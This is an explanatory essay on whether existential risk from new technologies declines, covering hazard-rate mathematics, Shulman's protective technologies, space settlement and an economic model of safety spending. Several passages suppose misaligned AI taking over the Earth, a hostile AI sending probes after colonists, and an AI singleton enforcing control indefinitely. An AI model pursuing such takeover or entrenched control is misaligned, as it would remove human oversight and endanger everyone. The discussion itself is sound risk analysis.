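# Does existential risk from new technologies decline over time?

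## What would it mean for existential risk to decline over time?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a given period, such as the next hundred years. For nearly all of history, the risk came from natural causes such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics. Nuclear weapons added a human-made danger in 1945, and some researchers expect engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence to add larger ones.

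A number of philosophers, scientists and economists think existential risk could decline even as new technologies bring new dangers. They hold that the risk is high now, or soon will be, but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries, because the means of averting catastrophe will improve too. Whether they are right affects how much good it does to reduce the risk today and how much a society should pay to do so. The claim that risk will decline can also mean several things, one of which is true even in a world that never gets safer.

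### The time of perils

People feared that humanity might destroy itself before anyone suggested that the danger might pass. According to Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, H. G. Wells lectured on the end of humanity around 1900, and Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein took up the question after the first atomic bombs. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a sequence of events that might repeat itself on many planets: life appears, then intelligence, then science, then inventions that can alter a whole world. Some civilisations limit what their members may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. He expected the critical period on Earth to last a few centuries, so a visitor arriving at a random moment in the planet's history would have less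 than one chance in 10 million of landing in it.

Sagan was partly answering the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had estimated how long the species would last by assuming that there is nothing special about the present. Gott concluded, with 97.5% confidence in each bound, that humans would be around for at least another 12 years and at most another 8 million years. Sagan thought the present was special because technology could for the first time both wipe out the species and carry people to other worlds, where they would survive a disaster on Earth. He therefore judged humanity's short-term prospects to be worse than Gott's figures implied, and its long-term prospects to be better only if it survived the short term.

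The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar claim a decade before. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) quotes Parfit's 1984 remark that the next few centuries will be the most important in human history, and his 2011 remark that if people act wisely in that time, "humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill argues against the idea that the present is the hinge of history, but that is a claim about how much influence people have now. A period could be the most dangerous without being the one in which people can most influence the future.

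Toby Ord opens the first chapter of *The Precipice* (2020) with Sagan's passage and calls the period "the Precipice". He dates its start to the first atomic explosion in 1945. He puts existential risk at about one in six for this century and argues that humanity cannot survive many centuries at that level. He therefore expects the period to end within a few centuries, either because people reduce the risk to a sustainable level or because they destroy themselves.

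This argument gives a good reason to think that a period of very high risk will be short, but not that safety will follow, since the period could also end in extinction. Ord does not claim otherwise. He expects the risk to be higher next century, and higher again in each century after that, if humanity's power keeps outgrowing its wisdom. He thinks humanity will probably get through, because people cause these risks and can therefore address them, and he told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he believes this is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face.

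Later writers turned the phrase into a hypothesis, but they do not all define it the same way. In *Time of perils*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, the hypothesis is only that existential risk is unusually high at present. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper critical of the idea, uses a stronger version, in which risk stays high for several centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives. The drop is the part that needs an argument, and for a long time it received little. Even the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), who model such a drop in *Existential Risk and Growth*, accept that supporters of the hypothesis have mostly asserted it.

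### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

These authors use the tools that actuaries apply to human lifetimes to define exactly what would have to decline. The tools suit the subject because an existential catastrophe, like a death, is permanent and can happen only once. A collapse with no possibility of recovery would count as an existential catastrophe, and so would a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A new dark age would not count, however terrible, if civilisation recovered after a thousand years.

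The hazard rate, written λ(t), is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time t, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard rate added up from now until t. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by then, and the three fit together in one formula:

S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds

The formula follows from dividing time into very short slices. Humanity survives a slice of length ds with probability 1 − λ(s) ds, and its probability of surviving to time t is the product of these probabilities over every slice up to t. As the slices shrink, this product approaches e raised to minus the integral of λ(s) up to t.

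Cumulative hazard can exceed 1, because it is not a probability. The chance of surviving a cumulative hazard of H is e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, 1 leaves 37%, and 2.3 leaves 10%. A 20% risk in a century corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.223, because e^(−0.223) is 0.8.

The claim that existential risk will decline can mean three things. The first is that the hazard rate will fall, so that people who reach the year 2200 will face a smaller chance of catastrophe in their next hundred years than people face today. This is the only one of the three that amounts to the world becoming safer. The second is that most of the total probability of catastrophe lies early. The third is only that the best estimate of the hazard will fall as people learn more, which could happen even if the true hazard had been low and steady all along.

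Catastrophe can be more likely to strike in earlier centuries than in later ones even if the risk facing each century's people never falls. Suppose that risk is 20% in every century forever, the figure *High risk, low reward* uses for a pessimist's view of the present century. Seen from today, the chance that catastrophe strikes in the first century is 20%. It can strike in the second only if humanity survives the first, so the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The chance is 12.8% for the third century and about 10.2% for the fourth, and about two-thirds of the total probability falls within the first five centuries. This decline is easy to mistake for growing safety, but it occurs only because humanity is less likely to survive to each later century. If humanity does reach the tenth century, people then will face the same 20% risk as people in the first.

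*Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an informal paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, distinguishes the two quantities mathematically. The event density, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time as seen from the start, tends towards zero as survivors run out, but the hazard rate need not. A forecast that gives the 23rd century a lower chance of extinction than the 21st is therefore not enough to show that safety is growing. Each century's figure must first be divided by the chance of surviving to the start of that century. In the example, dividing 12.8% by the 64% chance of surviving two centuries gives the original 20%.

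### When a falling hazard is enough

At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about two chances in ten billion of surviving a hundred. A lower constant risk would only delay catastrophe. *What is existential security*, an essay built around extracts from Ord's book, quotes his calculation that at 1% per century humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, which is 5% of the time it has already existed.

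Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general condition. Since S(t) is e^(−H(t)), the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the cumulative hazard stays finite however far into the future one adds it up. The hazard rate must therefore head towards zero, at least roughly speaking, though it can jump up now and then along the way. (Their survival probability covers catastrophes of human making. They set natural ones aside, citing an estimate that these have a hazard below one in 870,000 per year.)

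A hazard rate can fall towards zero too slowly to leave any chance of surviving for ever. Two worlds that both start with a 20% risk in the first century can have very different prospects. In the first, the risk halves every century (20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on). The cumulative hazard approaches 0.43, so the chance of surviving for ever is about 65%. Total risk is about 35%, and 20 of those 35 percentage points fall in the first century. In the second, the risk is 20% divided by the number of the century (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on). It falls to one in 5,000 by the thousandth century, but the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero.

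| Risk profile | Risk in centuries 1, 2, 3, if reached | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 | After 1,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 20% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 11% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 20% divided by the century's number | 20%, 10%, 6.7% | 54% | 34% | 22% | 0 |
| 20%, halving every century | 20%, 10%, 5% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The lower two rows are identical for the first two centuries. Someone who measured the risk perfectly throughout that time could not tell which of the two worlds they were in, although one has a good chance of lasting for ever and the other has none. The worlds differ in how the risk behaves in the very long run, which a few centuries of records cannot show. The decline does not have to be as fast as a halving each century. If the risk were 20% divided by the square of the century's number, it would fall far more slowly than that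 in later centuries, and humanity would still have a 70% chance of lasting for ever. In Ord's own example, also in *What is existential security*, the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, which gives about a 90.5% chance that catastrophe never comes. He uses "existential security" to mean that the risk is low and stays low.

The table also shows that the hazard rate can fall without risk being concentrated early, and that risk can be concentrated early even if the hazard rate is constant. If the risk in each century is 20% divided by the century's number, the hazard falls from the start, but 22% of the total probability of catastrophe lies more than a thousand centuries away. If the risk stays at 20% per century, 89% of the total lies within the first ten centuries. For a given risk in the first century, a decline afterwards makes catastrophe come later or not at all. Only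 the bottom row shows risk that is front-loaded in the useful sense, with a hazard that is high early and much lower afterwards, so that most of the total risk falls early.

The words "for ever" perhaps should not carry much weight, because the cumulative hazard has to be finite only if the future has no end. If the future is very long but bounded, what matters is how large the cumulative hazard is by the closing date. Ord gives the Earth roughly another billion habitable years, or ten million centuries, and over that span the slowly declining profile still leaves a poor but nonzero survival chance of about 3%. Even a constant hazard can be harmless over a bounded future if it is small enough. The essay on existential security calculates that a steady risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

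### State risk and transition risk

So far we have treated the hazard as spread smoothly over time, but real dangers arise in at least two ways, which affect the survival curve differently. A state risk accrues for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. A transition risk, also called a step risk, comes from making a change, such as introducing a new technology. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, though it notes a few earlier mentions.

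Nuclear arsenals are a state risk. Every year in which the missiles stand ready is another year in which a war or a false alarm could set them off. For a transition risk the usual example is the arrival of AI systems more capable than people, where the danger lies in whether the first such systems have goals compatible with human interests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the arsenals carry a cumulative hazard of 0.1 per century, and that the arrival of such AI, 150 years from now, carries a single 10% risk. Taken separately, the two dangers give these survival curves:

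| Years from now | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arsenals kept for ever | 100% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| One risky transition at year 150 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The arsenals make the probability of survival decline exponentially, though it would level off at 82% if governments dismantled them in year 200. The transition makes it drop once, suddenly, and then stay level.

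The two shapes call for different timing. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* points out that it is better to reduce a state risk as early as possible, because each year of delay adds hazard that can't be undone. The date of a transition risk doesn't affect the chance of surviving to some later time, as long as waiting changes neither the size of the risk nor the hazard that follows it. Moving the AI transition in the table from year 150 to year 50 would leave survival at year 300 unchanged. When a risky transition would end a state risk, there is a case for going sooner. If the 10% transition also removed the danger from the arsenals, making it now would leave a 90% chance of lasting survival. Waiting a century first would lower that to 81% if the transition became no safer, and the delay would have to cut the transition's risk to about 0.5% to break even. These numbers are invented,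 and a smaller state risk would make the case for waiting much stronger.

The EA Forum entry associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, and infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new states. That association is loose, since people made nuclear weapons and the danger from them has persisted ever since. One technology can also pose both kinds of risk, a one-time risk when it arrives and a continuing risk for as long as it remains in use. For a similar reason, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the same forum, questions the usual assumption that superintelligent AI is a pure transition risk, with the danger over once its makers have aligned it with human interests.

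For the hazard rate to fall, dangerous states have to end or become safer, and dangerous transitions have to become rarer or less risky. A civilisation that eliminated every standing danger but took a 10% risk on some new invention each century would be no better off in the long run than one that kept its arsenals forever.

### This century or its first decades

The time of perils is usually measured in centuries, and the hypothesis can be true even if most of the danger lies after 2100. If the perilous period lasts five centuries, with a 20% existential risk in each, and almost perfect safety follows, then the total risk is about 67%. This century accounts for 20 of those percentage points, less than a third.

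Existential risk can decline within a century without changing the century's total. If the total is 20% and the hazard is constant, about 6.5 percentage points come from the first three decades. If the hazard instead starts higher and halves every decade, with the total still 20%, nearly 18 points come from those decades. A table of risks by century would show no difference between the two cases.

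Ord distinguishes work on the risk humanity faces in the next few decades from work on longer-run risk, and the balance between them depends on how risk is spread within the century. A safety programme that needs thirty years to take effect can reduce only the risk that remains after that. If humanity survived those thirty years, the remaining risk for the century would be about 14% if risk is spread evenly, and less than 3% if it declines steeply.

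## Why might new technologies become less dangerous as time passes?

Technology created most of today's existential risk, so it is not obvious why more technology should reduce it. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented things with unprecedented destructive power. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that future inventions will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that later centuries will be more dangerous than this one. Anyone who expects a decline therefore has to explain how people will soon learn to manage the dangers they create.

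There are several explanations, which differ in how many dangers they cover and how long the protection would last. Both matter for whether the hazard rate falls and stays low.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the pessimistic view, picturing all possible inventions as balls in an urn. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on that paper, explains that a white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare, and a black ball is one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it".

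Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* describes nuclear weapons as a grey ball in this scheme because they turned out to be hard to make. If anyone could have made them from glass, metal and an electric current, even the collapse of civilisation would not have removed the danger, because survivors would have remembered the method or rediscovered it once they took up physics again. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, civilisation would almost certainly be lost at some level of technology unless it had built up policing or global governance on an unprecedented scale.

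In Bostrom's urn model, if every new invention has the same small chance of being a "black ball" that devastates civilisation, and people keep inventing at the same pace, the hazard never falls. But the model is limited evidence about existential risk, because Bostrom counts a civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's people die or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so a world could be vulnerable in his sense and still have a low existential risk.

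Inventions affect one another, which is easy to forget when they are pictured as balls drawn from an urn. A beneficial invention that comes early can make a later one less dangerous, and this is the main reason to hope that the risk will decline.

### Protective technology

The researcher Carl Shulman has given the fullest list of protective developments. In a comment from September 2022, which EA Forum quotes in its entry on the time of perils, he judges that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gives seven reasons:

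| Development | What it would protect against |
|---|---|
| Greater wealth and better technology | Natural disasters |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere | Natural and engineered diseases |
| Advanced technology in neutral countries | Nuclear winter, the cold and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war |
| Cheap local production | Broken supply chains |
| Settlements in space | Disasters confined to one place |
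| AI aligned with human interests | Misaligned AI, and many other dangers |
| Technology that keeps policies stable | The breakdown of treaties, such as a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction |

Shulman (2020), in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, had already set out the case on disease in more detail than the comment does. The case starts with the falling price of sequencing, which means reading an organism's DNA or RNA. Sequencing can detect any pathogen, including previously unknown ones, and researchers have already used it to look for poliovirus in sewage. If prices keep falling, monitoring could spread from whole cities to single buildings, for example by sequencing the water that condenses in air-conditioning units. Shulman thinks many countries will probably have enough capacity for continuous surveillance by 2050.

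Once health authorities know who is carrying a disease, they can isolate the carriers, including those without symptoms. In the Italian town of Vò, universal testing for COVID-19 found 3% of people infected. The figure fell to 0.3% ten days later, and then to zero.

If isolation were not enough, physical barriers could keep the pathogen out. Shulman models these on laboratories of the highest biosafety level, where staff wear pressurised suits and powerful filters clean the air. Such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot to build, which is similar to the price of homes in San Francisco (close to $1,000 per square foot), and he expects mass production to cut the cost severalfold. Greenhouses would add a lot to the cost, because feeding one person takes thousands of square feet. He guesses that some rich countries could protect themselves with present technology, but only with years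 of warning and a mobilisation like that of the Second World War.

Shulman accepts the objection that no country would spend so much on a threat that might never appear, but answers that societies will become far richer and that spending will rise as the threat becomes more serious. The second point depends on people getting a warning that they survive. If the first engineered pandemic were also the worst, the extra spending would come too late.

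Still, this is a good case for a lasting reduction in one source of risk. Shulman thinks that biological risk could fall to about zero, and that there might be no period of high risk if the defences spread quickly enough. The reduction would last only as long as people kept the sensors running and acted on the results. He notes that compliance with testing and isolation during COVID-19 varied greatly between countries.

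Cheap local production would make a collapse less likely to be permanent. As manufacturing comes to depend more on designs and less on distant suppliers, a region that survived a disaster could rebuild from stored information and its remaining machines. Equipment that can make almost anything could also make weapons. But the ability to rebuild would help after any disaster that left survivors, whereas pathogen sensors help against only one kind. It would not help if a disaster killed everyone, or against a permanent tyranny.

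### Protective tools that people can misuse

Research meant to protect people can also create new dangers. In Shulman's example, a technology with a 60% chance of producing some benefit and a 40% chance of producing an equal harm has an expected value of only a fifth of the benefit. He favours detection and barriers partly because their designers do not have to work out every possible attack, and so do not produce a list for others to use. One drawback is that better protective equipment would also make accidents rarer in bioweapons laboratories, and the fear of accidents may be part of what discourages such work.

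Asteroid deflection is a harder case. *High risk, low reward* cites evidence that an impact in the Cretaceous period wiped out every land mammal weighing more than five kilograms, and a similar one might kill everyone today. Stockpiles of food would help a little, but full safety would require the ability to push a large asteroid off its course. Anyone who could do that could probably also push one towards the Earth, so Ord thinks research on deflection would be a bad idea. Miners and armed forces would probably use the technology too, and Thorstad reports that their use would be more likely to send asteroids towards the Earth than away from it.

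Asteroid deflection could plausibly increase existential risk. Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand over the next century. The total would rise if deflection eliminated that risk but created a one-in-five-thousand chance that somebody would use it to cause an impact. A protective tool is most likely to do net harm when the danger it guards against is already very small. The risk from engineered disease is probably not that small, and a sequencing machine cannot start a pandemic by itself. The asteroid case therefore shows that protective research can backfire, but not that it usually will.

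### Defence that overtakes offence

A technology can help both attackers and defenders and still favour defenders in the end. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to a conflict as both sides invest more in it. Its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws use contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into its prospects of success. In both models, growing investment favoured the attacker while investment was low and the defender once it was high.

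An invented example shows how this could happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of one another. Defenders repair whatever they find. The attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders miss it, which has probability p(1 − p), so the chance that they have at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10. More investment raises p for both sides equally:

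| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

When attackers and defenders invest little, they find few flaws. As investment rises, attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but eventually defenders find almost every flaw and leave little to exploit. The danger therefore rises and then falls, as a time of perils requires, even if neither side becomes wiser or more restrained.

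The result is hard to extend to weapons that could end civilisation. The example works because the program has a fixed number of flaws and a repair exists for each. If programmers keep releasing new software, they also add new flaws, and defenders may never catch up. For some weapons there may be no equivalent of a repair, and a black ball is by definition a technology that ordinary defences cannot stop. The two models also cover only invasions and cyberattacks, so they are not evidence about pathogens or misaligned AI.

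Even so, they are a useful reply to the claim that more powerful technology must favour the attacker. Defenders could reduce a particular danger for as long as they kept investing heavily, but the reduction would be permanent only if what they were defending stopped changing.

### A limited number of dangerous inventions

If there is a limit to how many dangerous technologies can be invented, the risk from inventing them must eventually end. Suppose that 20 such inventions remain and that the transition to each carries a 2% existential risk. Humanity would have about a 67% chance of surviving them all. If 100 remained, the chance would be about 13%. A limit therefore guarantees some chance of survival, provided that every transition is survivable, but nobody knows how large that chance is because nobody knows how many dangerous inventions remain.

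A stronger objection is that people who keep drawing from a finite urn will eventually draw every ball in it, including any black one. Running out of inventions therefore makes people safe only if the urn held no black ball, or if they already had some protection when they drew it.

Rendall (2024), replying to Thorstad in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, points out that superintelligent AI may be impossible, in which case nobody will ever face the risk of building it. If it is possible, humanity may face that risk only once, so Rendall thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a state risk like nuclear war. He admits that some risk might remain after a successful transition to superintelligence, unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all competitors.

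Other inventions can also leave a state risk, as nuclear weapons did. A limited stock of inventions would permanently end transition risk, but not the risk from weapons and knowledge that people had already accumulated.

### Wiser people and better institutions

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and that people would "surely destroy" themselves if this continued. On this view, the risk could fall even if the technology became no safer, as long as the people who control it became more careful. According to *High risk, low reward*, Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect the "sanity level" of humanity to rise during this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. He thinks humanity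 as a whole could acquire them even if the average person did not, because a group can have properties that its members lack.

Thorstad mainly objects that these writers give few details. They do not explain why wisdom should increase sharply, or how this would end the danger within a few centuries. A decline in prejudice is a familiar and moderate trend, while a fall in existential risk from 20% to 0.1% per century would be a 200-fold change. He tests the idea on two of Ord's virtues.

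On unity, Thorstad reasons that a country which cares only about its own people ignores most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. If it has 5% of the world's population, joining a unified world would multiply the number of people it cares about by 20, so the importance it gives to existential risk could rise by a factor of 20 at most, far less than the pessimist needs. He says that many countries have at least 5% of the world's people. Only India and China do, but this makes little difference, since even the United States, with about 4%, would give a factor of about 25.

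A bigger gap in the argument is that Thorstad's factor of 20 limits only how much more a unified world would care about safety, while unity could also remove some of the reasons for danger. Countries keep nuclear weapons mainly because they fear other countries. If that fear went away, they might give up the weapons without caring any more about extinction than they do now.

Thorstad grants that governments can become more patient, for instance through citizens' assemblies that represent future generations or commissioners who protect them, and that such changes have drawn more attention to climate risks. But he doubts that impatient people would accept great sacrifices for the sake of the far future. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. This is convincing if safety requires great sacrifices for distant generations, but much of it may not. Shulman notes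 that a country losing a tenth of its output to isolation measures during a plague should be willing to spend that much to stop it, for the sake of people already alive. Thorstad allows that present benefits alone might justify some work on existential risk.

He also allows that several virtues together might be enough, but says nobody has made the case in detail. That seems right. Better institutions could reduce almost every man-made danger at once, which no sensor or vaccine could do. But history offers little reason to think they would last, and if they didn't, a less careful generation could inherit the weapons.

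### Settlement beyond Earth

After introducing the time of perils, Sagan wrote that every surviving civilisation must become "spacefaring" to stay alive. This is because separate settlements are unlikely to suffer separate disasters at the same time. If each settlement had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed by a local disaster in a given century, the chance that three settlements would all be destroyed in that century would be only 0.1%.

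Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would work well against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six, with only one in ten thousand from natural causes and one in a thousand from climate change. Removing both would lower the total from about 16.7% to about 16.6%. Most of the remaining risk comes from dangers that could reach other planets. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine could take over the whole Earth but not deal with a few colonists on Mars, or that people could release a pathogen everywhere on Earth but not send it to another planet. Settlements around distant stars would have years to prepare, but he thinks they will not exist for many millennia, which is too late to make the time of perils short.

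Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that not every settlement would have to survive. Some groups would leave the Earth to get away from its civilisation, and might cut off contact because they feared its machines and ideologies. A misaligned AI could not then spread to them by radio. If there were enough settlements, a few isolated ones could preserve a long future for humanity.

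One reader of Rendall's post objected that a hostile AI could send a probe instead of a signal, and that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Another doubted that a settlement on a hostile planet could survive without technology at least as good as today's, or without supplies from Earth. A third replied that a settlement could be useful without being fully independent, since it might only have to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back.

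Space settlement could also create dangers. According to The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* puts settlement in the same category as nuclear war and recommends avoiding it, or at least waiting several centuries. Deudney worries about war between settlements, but Rendall thinks such a war would be slow to wage and mostly pointless over such distances. Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars* argues that settlement could add a lot of security at a manageable cost if people do it well.

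More settlements could also increase some risks. Some imaginable weapons, such as machines that copy themselves and spread from star to star, might threaten every settlement no matter who built them. If each settlement had a 2% chance per century of releasing such a weapon, a lone settlement would face a 2% risk per century, but ten settlements would each face a risk of about 18%. So settlement could permanently remove the dangers that stay in one place, but it would do little about dangers that travel and could make them worse.

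### Advanced AI as a way out

Thorstad leaves AI out of his argument. In a footnote, he mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but says the questions involved are too difficult to settle in one paper. Rendall thinks this omission puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's conclusions.

New technologies might become less dangerous if developers build very capable AI systems whose goals fit human interests. Those systems could then help people find and stop dangerous projects, including attempts to build misaligned AI. Governments could agree to this and use AI to check that everyone was keeping to their treaties. It could also be imposed by force if one government or system became powerful enough to overrule all others, which Bostrom calls a singleton. Human institutions change as officials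 retire and voters change their minds, but in Shulman's example the same AI police systems enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Humanity would first have to survive the arrival of such systems, which many pessimists consider one of the largest risks. A power strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also keep a terrible regime in place forever.

Shulman adds a more general reason to expect stability. Unstable situations change, so the world will keep "bouncing around" until it reaches one that lasts. This is true, but extinction also lasts. If each century brings a probability r of existential catastrophe and a probability s of entering permanent safety, the chance that safety comes first is s/(r + s). If both are 20%, that chance is one in two. If s is 5% and r stays at 20%, it is one in five. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect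 the period of danger to end, but we cannot say whether it will end well without estimating how likely safety is compared with catastrophe.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall thinks it reasonable to put the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, whether that is a benign singleton, space settlement or an unforeseen development. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he said the figure was just his subjective judgement, though he was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low. AI is the only mechanism here that could plausibly reduce nearly every danger at once and keep the risk low, but nobody has yet shown how likely it is to do so.

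### Adding the dangers together

Most of these mechanisms work on one danger or a few, while humanity has to survive all of them. If the dangers are independent, their hazard rates simply add up:

λ(t) = λ₁(t) + λ₂(t) + λ₃(t) + …

Total existential risk can never be lower than the risk from its largest source. If engineered pandemics carry a 5% risk per century and misaligned AI carries 10%, a perfect defence against pandemics still leaves a 10% risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people often make the mistake of ignoring this background risk when they estimate the value of a protective measure.

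New inventions make the problem harder, because they add new terms to the sum. Suppose that each danger arrives with a hazard of 5% per century, and that protection halves it every century after that. Every single danger then fades away to nothing, but whether the total does so depends on what else arrives:

| New dangers after the first | Hazard in century 1 | Century 2 | Century 3 | Century 5 | Century 10 | Chance of surviving for ever |
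|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 90% |
| One per century, each starting a fifth smaller than the last | 5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 4.9% | 1.8% | 61% |
| One per century, each starting at 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 10% | 0 |

In the bottom row, people solve every problem they meet, at the same speed as in the other rows, and they are still in more danger after ten centuries than at the start. This is the most serious form of Thorstad's challenge. Answering it requires showing that dangerous inventions will become rarer, or less dangerous when they arrive. Faster protection alone would not be enough. If protection cut each danger by nine-tenths every century instead of by half, the total danger in the bottom row would still settle at about 5.6%.

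New technologies could be less dangerous if protections against them were in place before they were invented. Sensors that detect any pathogen, for example, would protect against engineered diseases that nobody has designed yet. Extending this protection to all technologies would require institutions or AI systems that could recognise a dangerous invention and stop it before it spread.

A system like that would have to be extremely reliable, because its failure would expose humanity to every danger it had been holding back. If those dangers would otherwise carry a 10% risk per century, and the system failed in one century out of twenty, the remaining risk would be about 0.5% per century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand centuries. For the risk to keep falling, the system would have to keep getting more reliable, or the dangers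 it holds back would have to shrink.

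## Does growing wealth eventually bring the risk down?

Rich people tend to buy more protection than poor people do. For example, a worker who badly needs the wages may take a dangerous job that a better-off worker would refuse. If whole societies behave the same way, economic growth could end a time of perils even if every new technology made the world more dangerous.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mathematical model of this idea, the hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls as a richer society buys more safety. They call this path the existential risk Kuznets curve. According to *Summary*, a digest of *High risk, low reward*, even Thorstad considers an earlier version of the model the best argument for the time of perils.

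### From pollution to extinction

The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Economists later applied the idea to pollution. Nancy Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998) is the closest precursor to the model described here. In Stokey's model, pollution grows with the economy for as long as people are too poor to want to control it, and drops sharply once controlling it becomes worth the cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a very similar formula, with the hazard rate in place of the damage from pollution.

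A society that reacts late to pollution still benefits, though, because people can see smog, measure it and clean it up afterwards, while no one can respond after extinction. It is also not enough for existential risk to fall below its earlier level. The cumulative hazard must stay finite for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

### The planner's choice

Let A be the level of technology, measured as the most that people could consume if they took no precautions. Let x be the fraction of this that they actually consume, so that consumption is

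C = A·x

If A is 10 and x is 0.9, people consume 9 units and give up 1 for safety. They might spend that unit on detecting pandemics, or lose it because the government has banned a profitable but dangerous process. Both count as the same kind of sacrifice in the model.

Technology grows at a constant rate g, and the hazard rate is

λ = c·A^α·x^β

where c is a positive constant. The exponent α (alpha) measures how much technology adds to the danger. If α is 1, doubling A doubles the hazard, provided that people go on consuming the same fraction. The exponent β (beta) measures how much restraint helps. If β is 2, halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter.

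Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, which concedes to the pessimist that technology makes the world more dangerous unless people do something about it. They assume that β is above 1, so that each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before. Their most important assumption is that β is greater than α. Since x = C/A, the hazard rate can also be written

λ = c·A^(α−β)·C^β

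If β exceeds α, the exponent on A is negative, so the hazard falls as technology advances while consumption stays constant. People can then always make the world safer without becoming poorer, by putting all the gains from growth into safety. If β were no greater than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

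An imaginary planner then chooses x at every moment to maximise expected welfare:

∫ e^(−ρt)·S(t)·u(C) dt, where u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

Here S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and u(C) is the welfare people get from consumption. Welfare is zero after a catastrophe and at a consumption level of 1, where life is no better than not existing. Utility curvature, written γ (gamma), measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If γ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption reduces the value they get from one more unit to about 35% of what it was.

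### Why the planner waits

Suppose the planner is considering whether to give up a little consumption. The cost is the welfare that this consumption would have produced. The benefit is the reduction in the hazard multiplied by what a catastrophe would destroy, which is the expected discounted value of the whole future. Call that value V. Comparing the two at full consumption, where x is 1, shows that the planner should give up nothing as long as

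A^(−(α+γ−1)) ≥ β·c·V

When technology is primitive, people are poor and need everything they can produce. The hazard is low, and the future is worth less because people start out poor. The left side is then larger than the right, so the planner makes no sacrifice and the hazard grows at rate αg per year.

As technology advances, the left side shrinks and V grows, so the two sides cross once. From then on the planner keeps reducing x, so that the welfare lost by giving up the last unit always equals the welfare saved. In the simulation described below, a year of life is now worth about four times a person's annual consumption. Once consumption has risen tenfold, a year of life is worth about 17 times that higher level.

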